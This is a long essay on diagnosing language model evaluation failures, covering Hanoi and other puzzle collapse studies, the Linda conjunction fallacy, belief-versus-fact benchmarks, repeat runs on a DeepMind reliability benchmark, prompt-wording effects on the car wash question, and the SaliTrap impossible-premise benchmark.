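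In the simplest case of Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy on a task of c steps is 1 − exp(−k/c²), where k depends on the model and the prompt. If k gives 95% accuracy at 31 moves, it gives about 4% at 255. A steady build-up of small errors can therefore look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. But a good fit does not prove the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli fitted two numbers for each model and task, and a different assumption about how errors grow did about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

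Apple's team had tried to rule out chance errors in another way, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. R1 then failed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. Unlucky draws therefore don't explain the collapse. But errors that build up inside the network could make a wrong token the most probable one, and temperature zero wouldn't prevent that.

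### Writing the procedure and following it

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens, but the models needed fewer than 5,000 for the program. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues were not persuaded, because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compare a model that answers with a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The objection has some force, but a model that produces a correct program at least has the procedure available. It fails to follow that procedure through hundreds of moves.

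Their own experiment with supplied algorithms supports the same conclusion. If the models had failed because they could not work out a solution, the algorithm should have helped, but on Hanoi it didn't. The team cites the same result for Checker Jumping as evidence that the problem is general. That comparison is weaker because the Hanoi algorithm gives the next move directly, while the Checker Jumping algorithm tries moves one after another and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

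Several teams then broke the task into smaller parts, with very different results. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks, even though each answer was short. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule. Su and colleagues let models move one disk at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. This also made performance worse, and the models kept returning to earlier positions. Su's team ran models without long reasoning and included the full history of moves in every prompt.

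Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, got much better results by leaving the history out of the prompt. They gave o4-mini the best strategy and the current position and asked for one move, using a fresh prompt each time. With up to 12 disks, its error rate on any step was at most 8%. Errors at that rate would still make a long solution fail, but voting can remove most of them. A model that is wrong on 2% of moves will complete 255 moves without an error only about 0.6% of the time. If it answers five times at each move and the majority answer is used, it will succeed about 98% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

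Pushkin and Abbé describe a 2025 system by Meyerson and colleagues that combined single steps with voting in this way and solved a Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves. They also cite work by Sinha and colleagues suggesting that models do worse when their context includes their own earlier mistakes, which could explain why fresh prompts help and a long record of moves does not. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also restarted from the current position but stayed close to Apple's original prompts, so the supplied strategy and the voting probably matter as well.

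### Newer models

Stronger models solve harder versions of these puzzles but still fail eventually. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle without letting them run programs. All six solved the first two levels of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did well, while the other four often failed from the second level on. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% correct, so its failure at the fourth level of Hanoi was not typical.

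These figures are hard to compare with Apple's because Utsho and colleagues report difficulty levels instead of numbers of disks. Their grader also rejects any answer with a formatting error, so some of the failures it recorded may be scoring artefacts too.

Checker Jumping allows a closer comparison. The models in Apple's study failed with about four counters on each side, which takes 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé got GPT-5.2 to solve 80% of puzzles with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves. They supplied the strategy, split the task into steps and had the model look several moves ahead when its answers disagreed. The remaining errors were concentrated on a few positions where the model was wrong more than half the time. In the hardest ones, it typically wrote one letter too many in a long row of identical letters. A majority vote among the model's answers could not correct this on its own,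 because most of the answers contained the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the counters would help. If so, the notation is another auxiliary demand.

None of these studies includes the models released since the summer of 2026, so the sizes at which models fail have probably moved again.

### Which findings hold up

The original findings do not stand or fall together.

| Finding in *The Illusion of Thinking* | Verdict | Reason |
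|---|---|---|
| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | Scoring artefact | The puzzles had no solution |
| Models fail River Crossing with three pairs | Real limit, but only of the models tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble at this size |
| Models fail Hanoi with more than 12 disks | Scoring artefact | The full list does not fit within the token limit |
| Models fail Hanoi from about eight disks | Real limit on writing out a long solution | Wrong moves come early, and two other teams found the same threshold |
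| Models reason less on the hardest puzzles | Undecided | They may be unable to continue, or may stop because of the expected length |
| A supplied algorithm does not help | Real limit for Hanoi, undecided for Checker Jumping | Raju and Netrapalli saw the same collapse on Hanoi, but the Checker Jumping algorithm still requires a search |
| Models lack a general ability to reason | Undecided | The failures depend heavily on the puzzle and on how the task is divided |

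The eight-disk result is the most useful to an evaluator. It holds up against the objections about token limits and random draws, but it concerns a model that has to produce the whole solution unaided, so it would be poor evidence about a model that can write and run a program.

### Does the model believe the wrong move is legal?

A false belief about the rules is unlikely to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet puts a large disk on a small one. Such a belief should also have spoiled its five-disk solutions, but it nearly always got those right. Even with eight disks, its first wrong move comes only after dozens of correct ones.

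The model might instead be wrong about the position. Utsho and colleagues say that the most common Hanoi failure is moving a disk that is not on top of its peg. An interpretationist could say that, at that moment, the model falsely believes the disk is on top. That belief would concern only one position in one game. Such beliefs cannot explain every mistake, because o4-mini still made some when Pushkin and Abbé stated the position in the prompt, and most of those were wrong choices of move.

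o4-mini's wrong moves in that test were usually slips, since the model gave the right move at least 92% of the time when asked again from the same position. An eight-disk solution that fails on every attempt is not a slip. The model has the procedure and applies it correctly for about 40 moves, but not reliably enough to reach the end, so the failure is not a clear case of unused knowledge either.

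On the dispositional account, belief is a matter of degree. A model that writes the correct program, usually picks the right next move and solves small puzzles has most of the dispositions of someone who believes the procedure is correct. Failing at move 40 counts against its reliability much more than against that belief. On the representational account, we would have to check whether the network still encodes the right position when it makes the wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues could not do this for the closed models because they had access to them only through the companies' interfaces.

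The model's estimate of its own limits is a better candidate for a false belief. Igbinedion and colleagues asked the models how many tokens the solution had required. When a model had complained about length, its estimate was about 24% too high on average; otherwise it was about 19% too low. Models also stopped early in the same way when asked to find the shortest path through a grid, as one would expect if a stable belief caused it.

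But the researchers asked for the estimate only after the model had responded, so it may not be what made the model stop. The error also seems too small to explain the stopping, since adding 24% to the 41,000 tokens of a 12-disk list gives about 51,000, which would still have fitted within Apple's limit. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model further on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length, the behaviour fell by more than half, although the training data included no new information about the model's limits. That result fits a learned habit of stopping at least as well as a mistaken belief.

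## Checking whether the model answered a different question

Even when the question, the answer key and the grading are all sound, the model may have answered a question the evaluator did not mean to ask. People do this too, and since the 1980s psychologists have argued over whether a famous error in human reasoning is an error or a sensible answer to a different question. Their experiments suggest how to check for this in a model.

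### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

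It cannot be the more probable one. Let A mean that Linda is a bank teller and B that she is an active feminist. Bank tellers are either active feminists or not, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which is the conjunction rule. If 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 20 are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. In their view, people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

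They also considered the more charitable explanation that, next to the longer statement, "Linda is a bank teller" can sound like "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, the students broke no rule. So they had 119 other students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to hear a contrast, and 82% still rated the longer statement higher. The figure fell to 57% when the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. It was 56% when students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, and 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

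Practising physicians did no better than the students. On similar questions about a patient's symptoms, they broke the rule 91% of the time on average. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them how they had interpreted an option that named a single symptom. Sixty said they had taken it as one of possibly several symptoms, which is the reading the rule requires.

### What people take "probable" to mean

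Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, blamed a different ambiguity, the meaning of "probable". They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect a speaker to say only what is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because anyone can compare the two statements without reading it. A listener who assumes the description matters will therefore take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "supported by the evidence", and "feminist bank teller" is a good answer in that sense.

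In a test of this, 18 students answered the problem and then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation. But the students explained the word after answering, so some may have fitted the explanation to their answer.

Another experiment avoids that problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked students how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose, and then asked about probability. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%.

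Asking for numbers of people had a larger effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students in one experiment broke the rule, and only 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found a similar effect with a question about heart attacks in men over 55. Violations fell from 65% to 25% when they asked for a number out of 100 instead of a percentage.

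Tversky and Kahneman thought this happens because counting helps people picture one group inside another and so notice the rule. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it happens because "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. They kept the 200 women in the description but asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, and 67% of students broke the rule. That favours their explanation, although these groups had only about two dozen students each. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also estimated that a little under half of the usual improvement comes from asking people to estimate amounts instead of ranking statements.

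### The part that survives

People still make the error when the question leaves out the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Yet 65% of those playing for real money preferred the longer sequence.

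Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that the students may have thought the order did not matter. If so, the longer sequence is the better bet, because the probability of two greens in six rolls is 0.082, and that of one green in five rolls is only 0.041. Their explanation could be true, but it shows how easily an interpreter can find a reading to defend a wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman had warned against defending people's answers with interpretations that those people would not accept.

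Later experimenters tried to rule out the alternative readings. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) used bets and statements that could only be read as conjunctions, and found the fallacy as often with bets as with the usual wording. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) also used bets, discouraged the "and not a feminist" reading, and still saw frequent violations of the conjunction rule. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) reviewed about a hundred papers and concluded that no control for misreading had made the effect disappear.

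Hertwig and Kahneman also tried to settle the matter together, with Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, and proposed replacing "and" with "and are". In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people and found no support for Hertwig's suspicion. The conjunction effect appeared for Linda even when people estimated numbers, but not for James, a second imaginary person. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

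Misreading therefore explains some of the wrong answers about Linda but not all of them. The share it explains depends on the wording, and a single percentage from one version of the question is not enough to determine it.

### Models that correct a belief instead of reporting it

Language models make a similar error with questions about what a user believes. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) collected 500 true statements on subjects such as history, law and medicine, and made a slightly altered, false version of each. From these they built KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user says "I believe that [statement]" and then asks "Do I believe that [statement]?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, whether or not the statement is true.

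When users stated a belief and asked whether they held it, the 15 models confirmed 92.1% of the true beliefs but only 54.4% of the false ones. For example, a user said he believed that "octothorpe" was another name for the % symbol (it is a name for #) and asked whether he believed this. GPT-4o told him that his belief was incorrect and answered no.

Despite such answers, the models evidently can tell a belief from a fact, at least most of the time. When Suzgun and colleagues attributed the false beliefs to a third person, such as James, the models confirmed 80.7% of them. Grice's point about relevance may explain the difference. Someone who has just said what he believes has no ordinary reason to ask whether he believes it, so he probably wants to know whether he is right. A question about what James believes sounds more like a comprehension exercise.

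The pattern also appeared in the published version of the study, which covered 24 models. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the business school lecturer Carlos Carrasco-Farré described the failure as "a premature fact check". He wants a model to first register what the speaker believes, then correct the belief if appropriate.

### Telling models not to check the facts

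In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested the fact-checking explanation on ten open-weight models. They used the same 1,000 statements but replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, including "suppose", "am certain", "vaguely remember" and "seriously doubt". For each expression, they measured how much more often models confirmed the user's attitude when the statement was true than when it was false.

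The gap was 28 percentage points with "believe", rose to 50 with "vaguely remember", and reversed to −14 with "seriously doubt". The reversal is good evidence that the model was checking the facts. A model that does so will say yes when the user doubts something false, because the doubt is justified, and no when the user doubts something true. A model that just had trouble with false statements would not do better on them when the wording changed to "seriously doubt".

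Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence reminding the model to answer about the user's stated belief and not to check facts. Average accuracy on false statements across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. When the added sentence instead told the model to check facts first, accuracy fell to 37.2%. In *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, an earlier version of the study with nine models, the instruction not to check facts raised accuracy from 51% to 88%.

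The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how often each one confirmed the user's belief when the user said "believe".

| Model | True statement | False statement | False statement, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 100% |
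| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Most of these models had the ability and used it when given the instruction. The misreading appears in some of the written reasoning. When asked whether a user had assumed something false about the First Crusade, Gemma 3 12B wrote, "The question asks if the statement within it is true."

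Llama 3.2 3B probably has other difficulties with the task, because it confirmed only 41% of true beliefs, and checking a true statement should usually lead to "yes". The other models also still made some errors after the clarification. With "vaguely remember", accuracy on false statements rose only from 33.4% to 62.0%.

A weakness of the design is that "yes" is always right, so an instruction that merely made models say yes more often would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which shows that the models were not just picking the first option, but they may still have preferred the word "yes".

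In another experiment, which had a better control, they reduced a model's attention to the statement while it answered. Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed that the user held a false belief 71% of the time, up from 59%. When asked whether the same statements were true, it still correctly rejected 80% of the false ones, down from 83%, so it had not simply become more agreeable. The other nine models improved little or not at all. To test the instruction in the same way, an evaluator could have a user state one belief and then ask the model whether he holds the opposite one, so that the right answer is no.

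Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, and the largest Llama and Gemma models in their study already made few errors, so KaBLE's low 2024 average is a poor guide to how a current frontier model would perform. The error still matters to users when a model makes it. For example, an assistant that takes notes for a doctor should record that a patient believes he has cancer, whether or not he has it.

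### Stating the intended reading

The experiments on Linda and on KaBLE suggest the same check. The evaluator first looks for a reading of the question on which the model's answer would be right. In the car wash question, for example, "walk" would be right if the car were already there. The evaluator then adds a sentence that rules out this reading and runs both wordings several times. If the error rate falls from e₀ to e₁, the clarification has removed (e₀ − e₁)/e₀ of the errors.

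The next table applies this formula to the results above. The last two rows are averages over Nguyen and Salim's ten models.

| Change to the question | Errors before | Errors after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, adding "whether or not" | 82% | 57% | 30% |
| Linda, choosing a bet | 85% | 56% | 34% |
| Linda, asking how many of 200 women | 88% | 13% | 85% |
| Heart attacks, asking for a number out of 100 | 65% | 25% | 62% |
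| False statements with "believe", told not to fact-check | 38% | 7% | 81% |
| False statements with "vaguely remember", told not to fact-check | 67% | 38% | 43% |

A large share suggests misreading but does not prove it, because the new wording may have helped in some other way. For example, if Tversky and Kahneman are right about why counting helps, asking "how many" partly gives away the solution. The added sentence should therefore clarify the question without showing how to solve it. "Linda may or may not be a feminist" does this, but "Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller" supplies the reasoning that the question was meant to test.

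A control sentence of about the same length that doesn't resolve the ambiguity helps show whether any extra text would have had the same effect. Nguyen and Salim's instructions allow this comparison, since all of them mention the user's stated belief. Accuracy with the four belief expressions was 56.8% when the instruction said only that the model might or might not check facts, compared with 80.7% when it ruled out fact-checking.

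An evaluator can also ask the model, in a separate run, to restate the question without answering it. This is like Hertwig and Gigerenzer's paraphrase task, except that the model has no earlier answer to justify. If the restatement is right but the model's answer was wrong, misreading is a less likely explanation, though the model may read the question differently when it is trying to answer.

Tversky and Kahneman called an answer a fallacy only if most people who gave it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real mistake and should have known better. People who had misread the question would say they had known the answer all along. This test works less well with models, which tend to agree with the user and may accept a correction whatever caused the original answer.

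Finding a misreading does not end the check, because the model may also have answered the other question incorrectly. A user told GPT-4o he believed that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and asked whether he believed it. GPT-4o answered no, saying that they had not won. They had, but the model's information was out of date. It had addressed whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it, and it was wrong about the claim. A clarification that produced "yes" would have corrected the score but hidden the factual error.

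### Whether finding the right reading is part of the task

One could object that this check is too generous. People rarely spell out what they mean, so a model that needs the intended reading explained lacks a skill that a competent listener has. Some benchmarks test this skill on purpose. SimpleBench asks about space and time, social situations and wording that is meant to mislead. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, it has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers the whole set five times.

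People used to do much better than models on SimpleBench. The human average is 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable had reached 81.9% by June 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored 86.6%, according to Tabbit, which cites the public leaderboard. The statement on SimpleBench's page that people outperform every model is now crossed out.

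The human average comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 91%. That range includes both Claude scores, so neither Claude Fable's deficit nor Claude Fable 5.1's lead is good evidence of a real difference. The older gap of 42 points was far too large for the small sample to explain.

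Choosing a reading does take skill, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer would say that people who get the Linda problem wrong are using that skill. These people assume that the description is there for a reason, as it would be in almost any conversation. A trick question includes details that don't matter, which misleads readers who make this assumption, so it also measures how suspicious the reader is.

A warning can make readers more suspicious. Hertwig and Gigerenzer describe a 1997 experiment in which Donovan and Epstein told people that the problems were statistical, possibly in disguise, and asked them to ignore distracting information. Violations of the conjunction rule on the Linda problem were about 30 points below their usual level, though Donovan and Epstein still concluded that conversational rules could not explain the problem's difficulty. If a model fails a SimpleBench question but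 passes it after a similar warning, it can do the reasoning, but the result doesn't show that it would notice the trick without help.

A misreading is the model's mistake if nearly everyone else takes the question in the intended way, but if careful readers disagree about what it means, the question needs rewriting. To find out which is the case, an evaluator has to ask people what they think the question means as well as what the answer is. Nguyen and Salim tested no people, so their results do not show how many would also take "Do I believe that?" as a request for a fact check.

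Until someone does ask, reporting the scores for both wordings is fairest. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33% of false beliefs under the original wording and 96% under the clarified one. A company whose customers will type questions without explanations should plan around the 33%, but the 96% is better evidence of whether the model can tell a belief from a fact.

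## Repeating, rewording and breaking up the question

If a model has understood the question and its answer is still wrong, three tests can narrow down the cause. The evaluator first repeats the question unchanged, then rewords it to remove anything that makes the task needlessly demanding, and finally asks separately for the piece of knowledge that the answer left out. Repetition has to come first, because otherwise the evaluator may credit the new wording with fixing an error that would have gone away by itself.

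### Repeating the question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that three of the four vary the wording, objects or layout of a seed question but keep its logic.

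The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed every time, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues call the stricter measure family pass^4. According to Faisal, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) relays a report that even GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, could not give 16 right answers in a row.

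The scores are not simple counts of families, though. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives the number of families as 136, and 92.4% of 136 is 125.7, which is not a whole number. DeepMind ran each prompt six times, so the score is presumably the estimated chance that four runs of each prompt, picked from the six, are all correct. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four runs from six leave out a given run, so one wrong answer among a family's 24 would then cut its score from 1 to 1/3.

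The number of required successes changes what the result means. Suppose a model answers every prompt correctly with probability 0.97 and its errors are independent. It would get four right in a row with probability 0.97^4 = 0.89, but 16 in a row with probability only 0.97^16 = 0.61. The measure requires 16, so the models' 85.8% should be compared with 61%, and it is much higher. Comparing it with 89%, as if the measure required only four, would wrongly suggest that the errors were nearly all random slips. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so if its errors were independent, it would have got every prompt right in about 70% of the families. It did so in 92.4%.

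The errors must therefore cluster in a small share of the families. Slips can also cluster if a few prompts are harder than the rest, so clustering does not show that the errors are stable. The table shows three ways a model could be wrong on 3% of its answers.

| Where the wrong answers fall | Expected family score |
|---|---|
| At random over all prompts | 61% |
| On one prompt in 12% of the families, which the model always gets wrong | 88% |
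| On all four prompts in 15% of the families, each wrong one time in five | 85% |

The last two rows are both close to the observed 85.8%, although every error is stable in one and a slip in the other. Telling which is nearer the truth requires the results of the six runs for each prompt.

The five best models scored 100% on family pass@4, but this does not show that they can solve every prompt. Faisal describes the measure as solving a family at least once, which would let a model fail one of the four prompts on every run and still get full credit for the family.

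An evaluator with access to the model can rerun the questions it failed. GPT-6.2 Astra would get about 12 answers wrong in one pass through the exam, and running each of those questions ten more times would take little time. The original failure should not count, since it is the reason the question was chosen. If at least nine of the ten new answers are right, "slip" is a reasonable verdict, because a model that was right only half the time would do that well about 1% of the time. But that score doesn't show that the slip is rare. Even after ten right answers out of ten, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, and it would take 59 right answers in a row to show that it is below 5%.

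The new runs should use the same settings as the first, unless the software always picks the most probable token. In that case the evaluator has to turn on random sampling. Otherwise, repeated runs will mostly return the same answer, and an error will look stable even if the model gives the right answer almost the same probability. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the early study of the car wash question, used a temperature of 0.7 for this reason.

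### Rewording the question and making it less demanding

That study also shows how much the prompt can affect an error that persists when the question is repeated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each of six prompts. One component of the prompts was STAR, a job-interview template in which the model sets out the situation, task, action and result. Another was a profile describing the user as at home, with her Honda Civic in the driveway. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

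| Added to the question | Answered "drive" | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 | 12–54% |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 62–97% |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 | 75–100% |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |

The rise from 0 to 85% is far too large to be luck, but the last two steps could easily be, since 95% and 100% differ by a single answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* nevertheless concludes that perfect reliability requires both the profile and the background.

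The profile rules out the charitable reading that the car is already at the car wash. The model still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 runs, so a misreading of that sort explains at most a minority of its errors.

STAR seems to have worked because its task line made the model state the goal. In all 17 correct answers, the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had written that the task was to get the person there. The template doesn't mention cars, so the model supplied the missing fact itself. This is good evidence that the model had the knowledge but wasn't using it, at least for this model and this question.

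A scoring fault also nearly made the experiment's reported results wrong. The first grading program looked for the words "walk" and "drive", classed a response as ambiguous if it discussed both, and scored every prompt at 0%. A second program looked for phrases that recommend one or the other. It had to remove formatting first, because the asterisks Claude used for bold text had broken the matching.

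The sequel, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same template into the real prompt of InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt was more than 60 lines long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never failed with the short prompt, but with the long one it was right in none of 20 runs with one user's profile and in six of 20 with another's. The paper attributes this to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before reasoning. In one reply, Claude recommended walking and then went through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there.

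This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differs from the short one in length, content and style as well as in the order it encourages. Deleting only the instructions about leading with the answer would test the explanation. The investigation began with a bug unrelated to reasoning. The app returned a stored answer because its matching code treated "should i walk or drive" and "tell me about yourself", which both have 22 characters, as nearly identical. Evaluators testing a product should therefore check that the question reached the model.

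*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* also counted how many replies mentioned that the car must be at the car wash. With the second profile, seven of the 20 did, but only two of those seven recommended driving. Four of the six correct answers never mentioned this requirement. Accuracy alone would therefore be misleading, because some of the model's wrong answers contained the knowledge it needed and some of its correct answers may not have depended on that knowledge.

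Before the car wash question existed, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied the general problem in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). They tested the same abilities with more and less demanding methods, such as asking a model for an outright judgement and, less demandingly, comparing the probabilities it assigned. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods on analogies, trick problems, word prediction and grammar. The gap was widest for models with the fewest parameters and the least training data. Those models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to current ones. But a long list of style rules could plausibly make a task harder for a stronger model in much the same way.

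The evaluator removes one demand at a time, for example by letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers, letting it answer freely instead of choosing between two words, or dropping rules about tone and length. Each version needs several runs, since a single success could be luck. If one change fixes the error, the demand it removed is a likely cause. The original score still measures what users will get from a product that keeps all the original demands.

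Versions that change the objects as well as the words test whether an error extends to similar cases. A false belief about car washes should also produce bad advice about a van, or about a car wash 80 metres away. An error that appears in only one version of a question is more likely to come from something specific to that version. The families in *Humanity's First Exam* would be useful for this test if DeepMind published results for each prompt, but 432 of the 544 prompts are private.

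### Asking for the missing piece alone

If the model still makes the error when the question is repeated and reworded, it may lack the knowledge it needs, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. SaliTrap, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in July 2026, has 1,145 items for studying this difference. Each item describes an impossible plan and includes numbers that make it look like an arithmetic problem. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand, carrying at most 8 kilograms per trip at 8 yuan per trip, and the only container is a funnel with its outlet open. The arithmetic gives 38 trips at a cost of 304 yuan, but the correct answer is that the plan fails because the sand would run out of the funnel.

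Other items involve navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field, studying after an exam to improve its result, or paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens. A language model judged whether each response avoided the trap, never mentioned it, mentioned it late, or mentioned it early but went on with the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. Eight models avoided fewer than 30%. On average, the models avoided the trap less often on items with more numbers.

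The responses that noticed the trap and went along with it are the most interesting ones. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap. Their formula for this rate, however, is

C / (C + L),

where C is the number of responses that noticed the trap early and complied, and L is the number that noticed it late. It leaves out every response that noticed the trap and refused. With R for the number of such refusals, the share of trap-aware responses that complied is

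C / (C + L + R).

The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it and complied | Compliance rate as reported | Compliance rate with refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 68.2% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 51.2% | 19% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 86.2% | 56% |
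| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 81.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 48.0% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 66.4% | 53% |

On the corrected figures, the Claude models usually acted on the problem when they saw it, while GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 went along with the plan slightly more often than not. Wu and colleagues' own figures show that GLM-5.1 noticed the problem in about 78% of its responses, although they say that both it and Kimi-K2 rarely notice anything wrong.

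Even the lower rates may be too high. Under the judge's instructions, a response counts as compliance if it identifies the trap early but continues with lengthy planning to satisfy the user. A response with a warning that the funnel will leak, followed by a plan for doing the job with buckets, could be counted this way, although most people would find it helpful. An evaluator would have to read a sample of these responses to estimate how many are real mistakes.

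Wu and colleagues took the cases in which four models had noticed the trap and complied, and asked the models again in three ways. The first put a note before the original item, saying that the task might contain an impossible premise and asking the model to say whether the task was feasible before answering. The second told the model that the item was a trap with an impossible premise, and told it to identify that premise. The third dropped the story and asked only whether the central statement was physically feasible, and why. The table shows how often the new response identified the problem and did not go along with it. The last column multiplies the third result by the share of failures that they retested.

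| Model | Told there may be a problem | Told there is a problem | Asked about the statement alone | All failures that the third question recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 19% |

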